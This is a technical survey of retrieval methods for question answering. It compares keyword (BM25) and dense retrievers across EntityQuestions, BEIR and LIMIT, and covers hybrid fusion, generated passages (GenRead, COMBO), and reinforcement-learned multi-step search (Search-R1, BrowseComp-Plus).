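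To test whether obscurity was the cause, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted entities into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links to them. DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25's results depended much less on frequency. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions. Its weakness on rare entities is a problem because those are the ones language models most need to look up.

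EntityQuestions probably overstates somewhat how well BM25 would do with real users, who misspell names and use nicknames. Every question in the dataset uses the entity's name as Wikidata lists it, which is usually the title of its Wikipedia article, and the search index includes that title at the start of each passage.

### Which repairs worked

Sciavolino and colleagues next trained DPR further on one type of question at a time, using training and test names with no words in common. Recall on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. On "Who was [E] created by?" it rose from 54.1% to 80.0%, above BM25's 72.6%. Training on a differently worded version of the question worked about as well. So DPR can handle unseen names if it has been trained on that type of question.

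Most of the improvement came from retraining the passage encoder. Retraining only that encoder brought accuracy on birthplace questions to 72.8%, while retraining only the question encoder brought it to 45.4%. Before the extra training, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions lay close together, which made it hard to match a question vector to the right passage. However, changing the passage encoder takes a lot of computation because it requires encoding all 21 million passages again.

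Training on birthplace questions also did little to help DPR with other types of question. Its average on EntityQuestions rose only from 49.7% to 56.2%, and its recall on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. Training on a mix of birthplace questions and Natural Questions kept recall on Natural Questions higher, at 70.8%, but left the EntityQuestions average at 47.4%, below where it started.

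A more promising approach kept one set of passage vectors and trained a separate question encoder for each of the 24 relationships. The average reached 68.4%, fairly close to BM25's 72.0%, with a passage encoder trained on a varied set of machine-written questions about Wikipedia. It reached 61.6% with the passage encoder trained on Natural Questions. A real system would first have to work out which of the 24 encoders a question needs, and a single question encoder for all 24 relationships scored 65.4%.

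Another option is to identify the main entities in the question and fetch the documents about them, without comparing the question with passages. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) take this approach in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* and report more accurate answers and faster searches than with either dense or keyword retrieval.

### Unfamiliar domains: BEIR

DPR's trouble with new question types raised doubts about dense retrievers in general, because they are usually trained on one or two large datasets and then used on other data. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested how well retrievers handle this change on 18 datasets, including biomedical articles, financial questions, tweets and arguments on disputed topics. None of the retrievers were trained for BEIR as a whole, although DPR had trained on one of its datasets, Natural Questions.

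The measure, nDCG@10, scores the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. If a question has one relevant document, at rank r, the score is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches that most of the dense models were trained on, the dense retriever TAS-B scored 0.408 and BM25 scored 0.228. Across BEIR, TAS-B averaged 2.8% below BM25, the dense model ANCE 7.4% below, and DPR 47.7% below. The best system scored 11% above BM25. It used BM25 to find 100 documents, then reordered them with a reranker, a neural model that reads the question together with each document. This took about 450 milliseconds per query on a GPU, while BM25 alone took 20 on a CPU.

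Part of BM25's strength came from how people had labelled the data. Nobody can check every document against every question, so annotators judge documents that existing search systems have found, and the benchmark counts all others as irrelevant. In a dataset of COVID-19 research, annotators had never looked at 31.8% of TAS-B's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. After Thakur and colleagues judged 980 more question-document pairs themselves, ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735 and BM25's only from 0.656 to 0.668, putting ANCE clearly ahead. TAS-B and DPR also gained but stayed well behind BM25. They checked only one of the 18 datasets this way, so the size of the bias in the rest is unknown.

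Dense retrievers have since overtaken BM25 on most BEIR datasets. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) evaluates 33 retrievers on the 14 publicly available BEIR datasets. The table gives nDCG@10 for BM25 and seven dense models. DBPedia, where the task is to find Wikipedia entities, is the BEIR dataset closest to EntityQuestions. The task in Touché-2020 is to find arguments on disputed topics.

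| Retriever | Average of 14 datasets | DBPedia | Touché-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.427 | 0.318 | 0.442 |
| DPR | 0.251 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Contriever | 0.464 | 0.413 | 0.204 |
| KaLM-Embedding 2.5 | 0.470 | 0.235 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.529 | 0.381 | 0.238 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.560 | 0.441 | 0.369 |
| GTE large 1.5 | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.216 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.612 | 0.494 | 0.362 |

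KaLM, Qwen3 and EmbeddingGemma date from 2025. NV-Embed-v2 beats BM25 on every dataset except Touché-2020, where no retriever beat BM25. Dense models may struggle there because they favour short texts. In the 2021 test, the documents TAS-B returned for Touché-2020 had a median length of 14 words, while documents in the collection average 292.

The DBPedia column suggests that newer models handle names much better than DPR did, but its entities may be less obscure than those in EntityQuestions. KaLM, which scored below BM25 on DBPedia, is very sensitive to the wording of its instructions and averaged 0.09 below its published BEIR score in this test. BEIR has also been public since 2021, and researchers often suspect embedding models of overfitting to it, while BM25 has only two constants to fit.

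Results are more mixed on less familiar text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) compares BM25 with eight leading embedding models and lists it among the two most consistent. But BM25 also helped select the passages that counted as correct, so this result has the same bias as the COVID-19 labels. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Grep All You Need?* that keyword matching also does well with search agents on questions about long conversations.

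### What a single vector can represent

A dense retriever represents each document as one fixed-size vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the vector's size limits which sets of documents a search can return, however well the model is trained.

Take n documents and suppose that, for every possible set of k of them, some question should return exactly that set. Suppose also that each relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than each irrelevant one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Every set needs its own question vector, and the margin forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Only so many points can keep that distance in a space of d dimensions, which gives

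$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With 1,000 documents and two relevant ones per question, there are 499,500 possible pairs. At γ = 0.1, the vectors need at least 13.12/2.40 ≈ 5.5 dimensions, which rounds up to six. With a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096.

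These are minimum sizes, and more dimensions are needed in practice. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents was retrievable. For 100 documents this took 19 dimensions, while the theorem requires only four. Extending the trend, they estimate that 768 dimensions could cover all pairs among 1.7 million documents and 4,096 dimensions all pairs among 250 million. These estimates are very rough because the experiment went only up to 45 dimensions.

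They also built LIMIT, a test set in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents about invented people and what they like, and 1,000 questions such as "who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two correct people. All the correct people come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in that group. The table gives the share of correct documents found in the top 100 when searching the full collection, and in the top two when searching only the documents about those 46 people.

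| Retriever | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per text | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Qwen3 Embedding has the highest BEIR average of the six single-vector models tested, but nearly the lowest score here. The theorem can't explain these scores, because the optimiser fitted all pairs among the 46 documents into 12 dimensions and Qwen3 has 4,096.

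Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how much of the failure comes from the limit. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each question, used an optimiser to search for a question vector that ranked the correct documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT and several from BEIR, such vectors could find more than 95% of the correct documents, while the models' own question vectors rarely found more than half. After further training on LIMIT, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model retrieved perfectly for the training questions but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones.

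The 95% is a generous upper bound because the optimiser was given the answers. A vector that works may exist even if a model has no practical way to produce it from the question. Wikum and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an artificial task that a small network could solve but a broad class of training methods can't learn in a reasonable time.

The limit hardly matters for ordinary questions. A question about Furset's birthplace needs one passage, not an index that can return every possible pair. The limit could matter for searches that combine conditions and should return a long list, such as a search for novels that are from 1849 or by George Sand. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed sets of questions and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while a moderate number of vectors per text is enough. On their benchmark,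 ANDOR, leading single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially.

LIMIT's low scores look more like the EntityQuestions problem. Each document lists dozens of likes, and a single vector has to represent them all, so "Hawaiian pizza" has little effect on it. BM25 matches the words themselves. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%.

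### Combining the two rankings

Since keyword and dense retrievers fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval. Adding the scores directly doesn't work well, because BM25 scores have no upper limit while the cosine similarity that many dense models use stays between −1 and 1. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher introduced in 2009, uses only the positions in each list:

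$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the ranked lists, and a document missing from a list gets nothing for it. According to *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024), 60 was the constant that worked best on average in the original tests, though the best value depends on the application. Here is an invented example for the question about Furset's birthplace:

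| Passage | BM25 rank | Dense rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of Arve Furset | 1 | 9 | 1/61 + 1/69 | 0.0309 |
| Biography of another Norwegian pianist | 30 | 1 | 1/90 + 1/61 | 0.0275 |
| Credits of an album Furset played on | 2 | 40 | 1/62 + 1/100 | 0.0261 |
| Gard Agdi | – | 2 | 1/62 | 0.0161 |

Furset's biography comes first although the dense retriever ranked it ninth, and Gard Agdi drops to last. The constant 60 makes agreement between the lists count for more than a high rank in one of them. A passage ranked 61st in both lists (0.0165) just beats one ranked first in one list and missing from the other (0.0164). This can also do harm, because if the dense retriever had ranked Furset's biography 40th, the biography's score would have fallen to 0.0264 and the other pianist would have come first.

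In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues tried a hybrid that used a weighted sum of the BM25 and DPR scores. With DPR trained on a single dataset, the hybrid reached 71.5% recall@20 on SQuAD, better than either method alone, and raised recall on CuratedTREC from DPR's 79.8% to 85.2%. On Natural Questions, it lowered recall from 78.4% to 76.6%, and the reader's exact-match score fell from 41.5% to 39.0%.

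Combining keyword and dense retrieval tends to bring only small gains over a good single retriever. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) quotes BEIR averages of 0.429 for BM25, 0.477 for SPLADE (a keyword-style retriever with learned word weights), and 0.485 for SPLADE combined with Contriever. In *Parameterized Dense-Sparse Fusion for Hybrid Retrieval* (2026), a tuned mix of the two methods did not always beat dense retrieval alone on SciFact, a BEIR dataset of scientific claims. Standard reciprocal rank fusion gives both lists equal weight, so a poor retriever can worsen the results of a good one.

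## Combining retrieved text with a model's own text and reasoning: GenRead and Search-R1

A system can combine retrieved text with a language model's own text or reasoning. GenRead (2022) has a large model write passages from memory, which a reader model can use alongside retrieved ones. This helps mainly on questions about a single, fairly well-known fact. Search-R1 (2025) trains a model to reason between searches, so that it can use one result to decide what to look for next. It helps most on questions that need several facts in turn.

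### Writing passages from memory

Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, used a 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-002. They told it to write a background document for a question, then gave it the document together with the question and asked for an answer. The same model did both jobs, so it received no outside information. In symbols,

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{d}p(a\mid d,q)\;p(d\mid q)$$

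where q is the question, a the answer and d a document. The formula has the same form as RAG's sum over passages, but the model's probability of writing a document takes the place of the retriever's weight. Nobody can sum over every possible document, so Yu and colleagues used a single one.

The table gives exact-match scores without fine-tuning. In each row except the first, InstructGPT read one document. WebQuestions is a set of questions that Google's search box suggested to users.

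| Document InstructGPT read | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| From BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| From DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| From Google | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Written by InstructGPT | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

InstructGPT scored 4.9 points higher on average when it read a document it had written. (The paper's text gives 6.9, which doesn't match its table.) The model's own document was about as useful as a Google result on the first two datasets and more useful on the third.

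Yu and colleagues think this works because writing a document is more like pretraining than answering directly is, so the model can use more of what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues later found something similar with thinking, where facts that a model had written down helped it to answer. But some of the gain may come from the form of the answers, because a document in the prompt may encourage InstructGPT to copy a short phrase instead of writing its usual long statement. This would explain why the gain was only 1.5 points on TriviaQA, which accepts many versions of each answer, but six or seven points on the other two datasets.

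### Getting ten different passages

Fusion-in-Decoder does better with more passages, but a model that writes ten documents about the same question tends to repeat itself. Asked what type of music Mozart composed, InstructGPT mentioned chamber music in nine of its ten documents and matched none of the other listed answers, such as opera. Yu and colleagues got more variety by showing the model different examples each time:

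1. InstructGPT writes one document for every question in the training set.
2. GPT-3 turns each question and its document into a vector of 12,288 numbers. A clustering program then sorts the vectors into K groups of similar ones, where K is the number of documents the reader will get.
3. For a new question, a program picks five question-document pairs from one group and puts them in the prompt as examples, and InstructGPT writes a document. The program repeats this for each group.

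With this method, the ten documents about Mozart matched "opera" and "classical music" as well as "chamber music". On TriviaQA, a trained reader scored 69.6% with documents that InstructGPT had sampled from a single prompt, 70.9% when the five examples came from anywhere in the training set, and 71.8% when the examples came from separate groups. The grouping itself seems to add about one point.

### Generated passages, retrieved passages and both

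Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Fusion-in-Decoder reader on each dataset and gave it passages from different sources. The scores are again exact match.

| Passages the reader received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from Wikipedia, found by DPR | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| Ten from Google | 45.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Ten written by InstructGPT | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |
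| Retrieved and generated together | 54.0 | 74.3 | 56.2 |

Combining retrieved and generated passages beat using the better source alone by 3.9 points on Natural Questions, 2.7 on TriviaQA and 1.8 on WebQuestions. To check whether the gain came only from giving the reader more text, Yu and colleagues replaced ten retrieved passages with ten generated ones, keeping the total the same. The mixture still clearly beat retrieved passages alone.

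Generated and retrieved passages complement each other partly because generated passages are more focused and retrieved ones more varied. On Natural Questions, the first generated passage contained the answer for 48.0% of questions, compared with 44.6% for the first retrieved passage. With 20 passages from each source, the figures were 74.5% for generated passages and 79.5% for retrieved ones. Extra passages from InstructGPT mostly repeat earlier ones, including their mistakes, while extra Wikipedia passages add new text.

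Generated passages are also easier to use. Yu and colleagues selected questions for which both the generated and the retrieved passages contained the answer. On TriviaQA, the reader answered 86.8% of these correctly from generated passages and 80.2% from retrieved ones. The difference was 3.4 points on WebQuestions and less than one point on Natural Questions. For a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, DPR retrieved a passage about the ancient games that mentions his sanctuary at Olympia, while InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia. In the accuracy formula, generated text raises u, the reader's accuracy when the evidence is there. This directness is dangerous when InstructGPT is wrong, because it states false answers just as plainly.

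Generated passages did worse than retrieved ones only on Natural Questions, partly because of problems with the answer key. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of these questions, of which their system got 49 right by exact match. They attributed 29 of the 51 misses to the dataset, because the answer had changed over time (13 cases) or the list of accepted answers was incomplete (16). For example, the key lists Selena Gomez as the person with the most Instagram followers, as the 2018 Wikipedia would suggest. The system answered Cristiano Ronaldo and was marked wrong because InstructGPT was trained on newer text.

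Generated passages also can't supply facts the model hasn't learned. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that on PopQA, GenRead generally beat plain closed-book answering but still did badly on less popular subjects, and that it gave smaller models little or no benefit. Yu and colleagues likewise found that of four sizes of InstructGPT, only the largest wrote documents more useful than DPR's passages.

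Generating the passages also takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues estimate that generating ten documents takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per question, roughly 3,000 times as many as a DPR search. DPR must first encode all of Wikipedia, but this happens once and takes only as much computation as generating documents for about 2,400 questions.

### When the two sources disagree

If InstructGPT invents a fact, the reader may receive one passage with the right answer and another with a wrong one. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) found in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* that readers tend to favour the generated passage in such conflicts. For example, when asked who plays Charlotte in the fourth season of *The Strain*, the reader chose Alexandra Breckenridge, named in the generated passage, over Rhona Mitra, named in the retrieved one.

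Their remedy, COMBO, pairs each generated passage with a retrieved one. One classifier estimates whether the retrieved passage supports the right answer, and another estimates whether the two passages agree. An algorithm then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. The Fusion-in-Decoder encoder reads each pair as one text, so it can compare the two passages. The table gives exact-match scores for a 770-million-parameter reader with ten passages from each source. HotpotQA is the only dataset in the table whose questions need several pieces of evidence.

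| Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Generated only | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Both, simply merged | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| Both, paired by COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

Simply merging retrieved and generated passages, without pairing them, gave most of the benefit on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where COMBO added only 1.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. On WebQuestions, this merging did slightly worse than generated passages alone. On HotpotQA, generated passages did 17 points worse than retrieved ones, but adding them to the retrieved ones raised the score by 1.7 points.

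Zhang and colleagues also sorted the development questions of Natural Questions by conflict rate. This is the share of pairs, each with one retrieved and one generated passage, in which only the retrieved passage contains the answer. If six of ten retrieved passages contain the answer and nine of ten generated ones lack it, the rate is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Where the rate was below 0.1, which covers more than half of the questions, merging raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.7%. Where it was above 0.5, merging lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 56.6%. Only 1.6% of the questions were in this last group, but these are the cases where retrieval works and memory fails, and they would be much more common in a test of obscure facts. Zhang and colleagues expected COMBO to help more on such a test but did not run one.

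### A question that one search can't answer

GenRead and ordinary retrieval both collect their text before the reader starts to work, which is a problem when the question doesn't name the thing the system needs to look up. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how its model handled a question that asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. Britney Spears launched the fragrance, and she was born in McComb, Mississippi.

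The passage that gives Spears's birthplace mentions a "perfume brand" but neither *Curious* nor *fragrance*. Apart from words like "in" and "a", it shares only *born* with the question. *Born* had an IDF of 2.4 in the example about Arve Furset, so BM25 gives the passage a score of at most 2.4. If *fragrance* occurs in 3,000 passages, its IDF is 8.9, and a passage of average length that mentions it once scores 0.4545 × 8.9 = 4.0. Thousands of passages about other perfumes would rank above the Spears passage. A dense retriever may connect "perfume" with "fragrance", but nothing in the question would favor Spears over other singers who sell perfume.

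Search-R1 answered it with three searches:

| Search | Query the model wrote | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curious fragrance information | Britney Spears launched the fragrance with Elizabeth Arden |
| 2 | Britney Spears birthplace | She was born in McComb, Mississippi |
| 3 | McComb, Mississippi location | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |

The second query depends on the result of the first, so a system that searches only once can't write it unless it already remembers who made the fragrance. Jin and colleagues also trained a version of the model to reason without searching, and it assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The third search added nothing, since the second had already given the city and the state. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model checking its own answer.

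### How Search-R1 works and learns

Search-R1 is a training method for ordinary language models, in this case Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. When the trained model gets a question, it goes through this loop:

1. The model reasons in writing about what it knows and what is missing.
2. If it needs a fact, it writes a query between two markers. The program stops the model and sends the query to E5, a dense retriever, which searches Wikipedia as of 2018.
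3. The program pastes the top three passages into the model's text, and the model goes back to the first step.
4. When the model has enough information, it writes an answer between another pair of markers. It has four turns in all, so it can search three times and still answer.

Earlier systems ran similar loops by prompting alone. IRCoT alternates reasoning steps with retrieval, and Search-o1 prompts a reasoning model to search when it needs to. Jin and colleagues instead trained a model with reinforcement learning on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The reward is 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise. It does not directly credit searching, writing a good query or reasoning well, so the model has to learn by trial and error which of these lead to right answers. The model searched more often as training progressed.

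The reinforcement learning algorithm in the main experiments, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the question and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. The ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The advantage A<sub>t</sub> estimates how much better the attempt turned out than expected at that point. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 to prevent large changes in probability. For example, if a token has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the ratio is 1.5, but the token contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.75. Raising the probability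 above 0.48 therefore doesn't increase the token's contribution in that update.

The mask I(y<sub>t</sub>) is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine. Without it, rewarding a right answer about Spears would also make the model more likely to produce the retrieved passage word for word, including the name of her maternal grandmother. Such passages could take up a large part of each attempt. QueryLM's pretraining also leaves search results out of its loss. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% over seven test sets with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with it and 26.2% without it.

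Reading more than three passages per search didn't help. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages may teach the model to rely less on what it retrieves.

### Single-hop and multi-hop scores

Jin and colleagues tested each method on seven question sets. Three contain mostly single-hop questions, which one passage can usually answer (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA). The other four contain multi-hop questions, which need several facts (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle). The table gives the average exact-match score for each group, calculated from their results. All the methods that search use the same retriever and the same number of passages per search.

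| Method | 7B, single-hop | 7B, multi-hop | 14B, single-hop | 14B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 22.7 | 14.6 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Prompted to reason, no search | 9.6 | 11.4 | 27.8 | 26.3 |
| Trained to reason, no search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 42.2 | 30.9 |
| Single retrieval | 44.2 | 20.0 | 42.9 | 17.1 |
| IRCoT | 33.4 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 22.3 |
| Search-o1 | 24.2 | 17.9 | 40.8 | 23.6 |
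| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 54.7 | 42.7 |

Retrieving once nearly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score on single-hop questions compared with answering directly. On multi-hop questions, it gave the 14-billion-parameter model no real benefit, and reasoning without search did much better. IRCoT and Search-o1 beat single retrieval on multi-hop questions only with the larger model, and never on single-hop questions. Small models seem to need training before they can search in several steps.

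Search-R1 beat single retrieval by 8 points on single-hop questions and 16 on multi-hop questions at 7 billion parameters, and by 12 and 26 points at 14 billion. These gaps combine the effects of repeated search and training. The single-retrieval model had no training on these datasets, while Search-R1 was trained on two of them with exact match as its reward, so it had learned what form of answer would be scored as correct.

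The two models that Jin and colleagues trained to reason without search allow a rough correction for the effect of training. At 7 billion parameters, that training raised direct-answer scores by 11.9 points on single-hop questions and 7.8 on multi-hop questions. If it added as much to single retrieval, the scores would be about 56% and 28%, compared with Search-R1's 52.5% and 36.1%. The same calculation at 14 billion parameters gives about 55% and 31%, compared with 54.7% and 42.7%. The gains might differ for single retrieval, because a model given a passage already has short phrases to copy. Still, these estimates suggest that Search-R1's entire lead on single-hop questions could come from training, while 8 to 12 points of its multi-hop lead probably come from searching in steps. A single-retrieval system with the same reinforcement learning would settle this, but the paper doesn't include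 one.

The multi-hop scores are also low in absolute terms. Even the 14-billion-parameter version answered only 24.1% of MuSiQue correctly, and Search-R1 does far worse on questions designed to require long web searches.

### What repeated search costs

Each extra search adds passages for the model to read and reasoning for it to write. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared a search agent with a fixed pipeline that runs once through a set of steps, including query rewriting and reranking. On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens, and took 1.5 times as long.

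They used four datasets: Natural Questions, financial questions, posts from a forum about English grammar, and claims to check against Wikipedia. Most questions have only one or two relevant documents. On the two datasets where they measured what a second search contributed, the agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents it got back were the same as before. The agent's nDCG@10, the measure that BEIR uses, averaged 43.9, slightly below plain dense retrieval at 45.5. The pipeline reached 49.5, mostly because of its reranker.

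The agent's advantage was in writing the first query. In a comparison without a reranker, the agent scored 51.7 on Natural Questions and the pipeline scored 43.9. The pipeline always searched with an invented paragraph that answers the question, a technique called HyDE, while the agent chose whether and how to rewrite the query. So flexible rewriting seems useful even in a system that searches only once.

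The agent used the search tool for only 49.3% of the claims that needed it. The paper attributes this to searching too often, but low recall on valid queries means the agent searched too rarely. The experiment evaluated the retrieved documents, not the final answers, so it can't show how much the extra resources improved accuracy.

Repeated search helps much more when the first search usually fails. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports an average recall@1, measured on labelled documents, of 8.4% for a single search. An agent that could search repeatedly and open documents reached 43.5% with GPT-5 mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full agent, which could send several queries in one search call, made about 4.8 tool calls per question. When limited to one query per search call, it needed 6.8 calls to reach about the same recall.

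A few searches are usually enough, at least for the standard multi-hop tests. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) tested six models on three sets of multi-hop questions with fixed limits on searches and tokens. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), accuracy in that experiment rose up to about three searches and then levelled off, and hybrid retrieval with reranking gave the most consistent gain. The review also describes a fact-checking system in which forcing extra searches raised the cost without improving accuracy.

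*Search-P1* (2026), which trains search agents with a more detailed reward, reports that most successful answers took one search for general questions and two for multi-hop questions. Failed attempts more often took three or more. Harder questions probably cause both the extra searches and the failures, so limiting searches would save money but wouldn't correct the failed answers.

### The best combination for each kind of question

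For questions about one well-documented fact, the best-supported combination is to search once, add passages that a strong model writes from memory, and give both to a reader model trained on both kinds of text. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Yu and colleagues' merged system scored 54.0% and 74.3% with a 3-billion-parameter reader, while the 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 48.6% and 67.6%. The readers had different training, and the GenRead system also relied on a 175-billion-parameter writer, so these results don't prove that merging is the better method, but they give no reason to expect repeated search to do better on such questions. Current models write out their thinking before they answer, which may already provide much of what GenRead's separate documents did, but neither GenRead paper could test that.

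When a fact is obscure or has changed recently, the evidence favours using retrieved text without generated passages. GenRead did poorly on unpopular subjects, and merging generated passages with retrieved ones lowered accuracy where the retrieved passages were right and the generated ones mostly wrong. This conclusion is partly an inference, because no experiment here merged the two sources on a test of rare facts.

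Multi-hop questions need a search that can build on an earlier result, but this doesn't require a language model that reasons. MDR, the retriever that Zhang and colleagues used on HotpotQA, adds the first passage it finds to the question and searches again. With MDR, a 770-million-parameter Fusion-in-Decoder reader scored 59.9% on HotpotQA, compared with 46.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Search-R1. MDR and the reader had both trained specifically for HotpotQA, which gave them a large advantage on that dataset. Search-R1 trained on HotpotQA too, but it also improved on three multi-hop datasets it had never seen, and that flexibility is the better argument for it.

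## Keyword and dense retrieval for search agents: BrowseComp-Plus

The multi-hop questions in the Search-R1 tests usually take two or three searches of Wikipedia. Questions in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 that OpenAI released in 2025, take far more because each describes its answer only through obscure clues. In one, the task is to name the school that an unnamed artist mentioned in a November 2019 interview. The clues are that the artist called social media "dangerous" and grew up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name took its current spelling around 1316. A search agent has to find the town, then the artist, then the interview.

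Agents usually attempt such questions on the live web, through a commercial search engine with a secret ranking method and an index that keeps changing. If one agent beats another, the model or the search engine could be responsible. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that researchers can change the model and the retriever separately.

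### Building the collection

BrowseComp has answers but no supporting pages, so Chen and colleagues had to find them:

1. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched the web for pages that support each clue. It failed on 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and were enough to answer the question. Of the 1,005 remaining questions, 830 passed.
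3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers added up to 100 Google results for each one as distractors.

Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer. The documents average 5,179 words, about 50 times the length of the passages that Karpukhin and colleagues indexed. The 830 questions may be slightly easier than the full set, because o3 had to find evidence for each one when given the answer.

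The agent has one tool, which returns the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents for a query, about 7% of an average document. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one document. GPT-4.1 judges whether the final answer is right.

### Two retrievers and seven models

The table compares BM25 with the largest Qwen3 Embedding model, a dense retriever with 8 billion parameters. "Evidence found" is recall, the average share of a question's labelled evidence documents that appeared in any of the agent's search results. All columns except the last are percentages.

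| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, dense | Searches per question, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7 | 42.9 | 35.5 | 52.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 6.0 |
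| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 3.9 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 1.7 |

Every model did better with the dense retriever, and most also needed slightly fewer searches. Search-R1, which learned to search by training on questions that need only a few facts from Wikipedia, usually stopped after one or two searches on BrowseComp-Plus.

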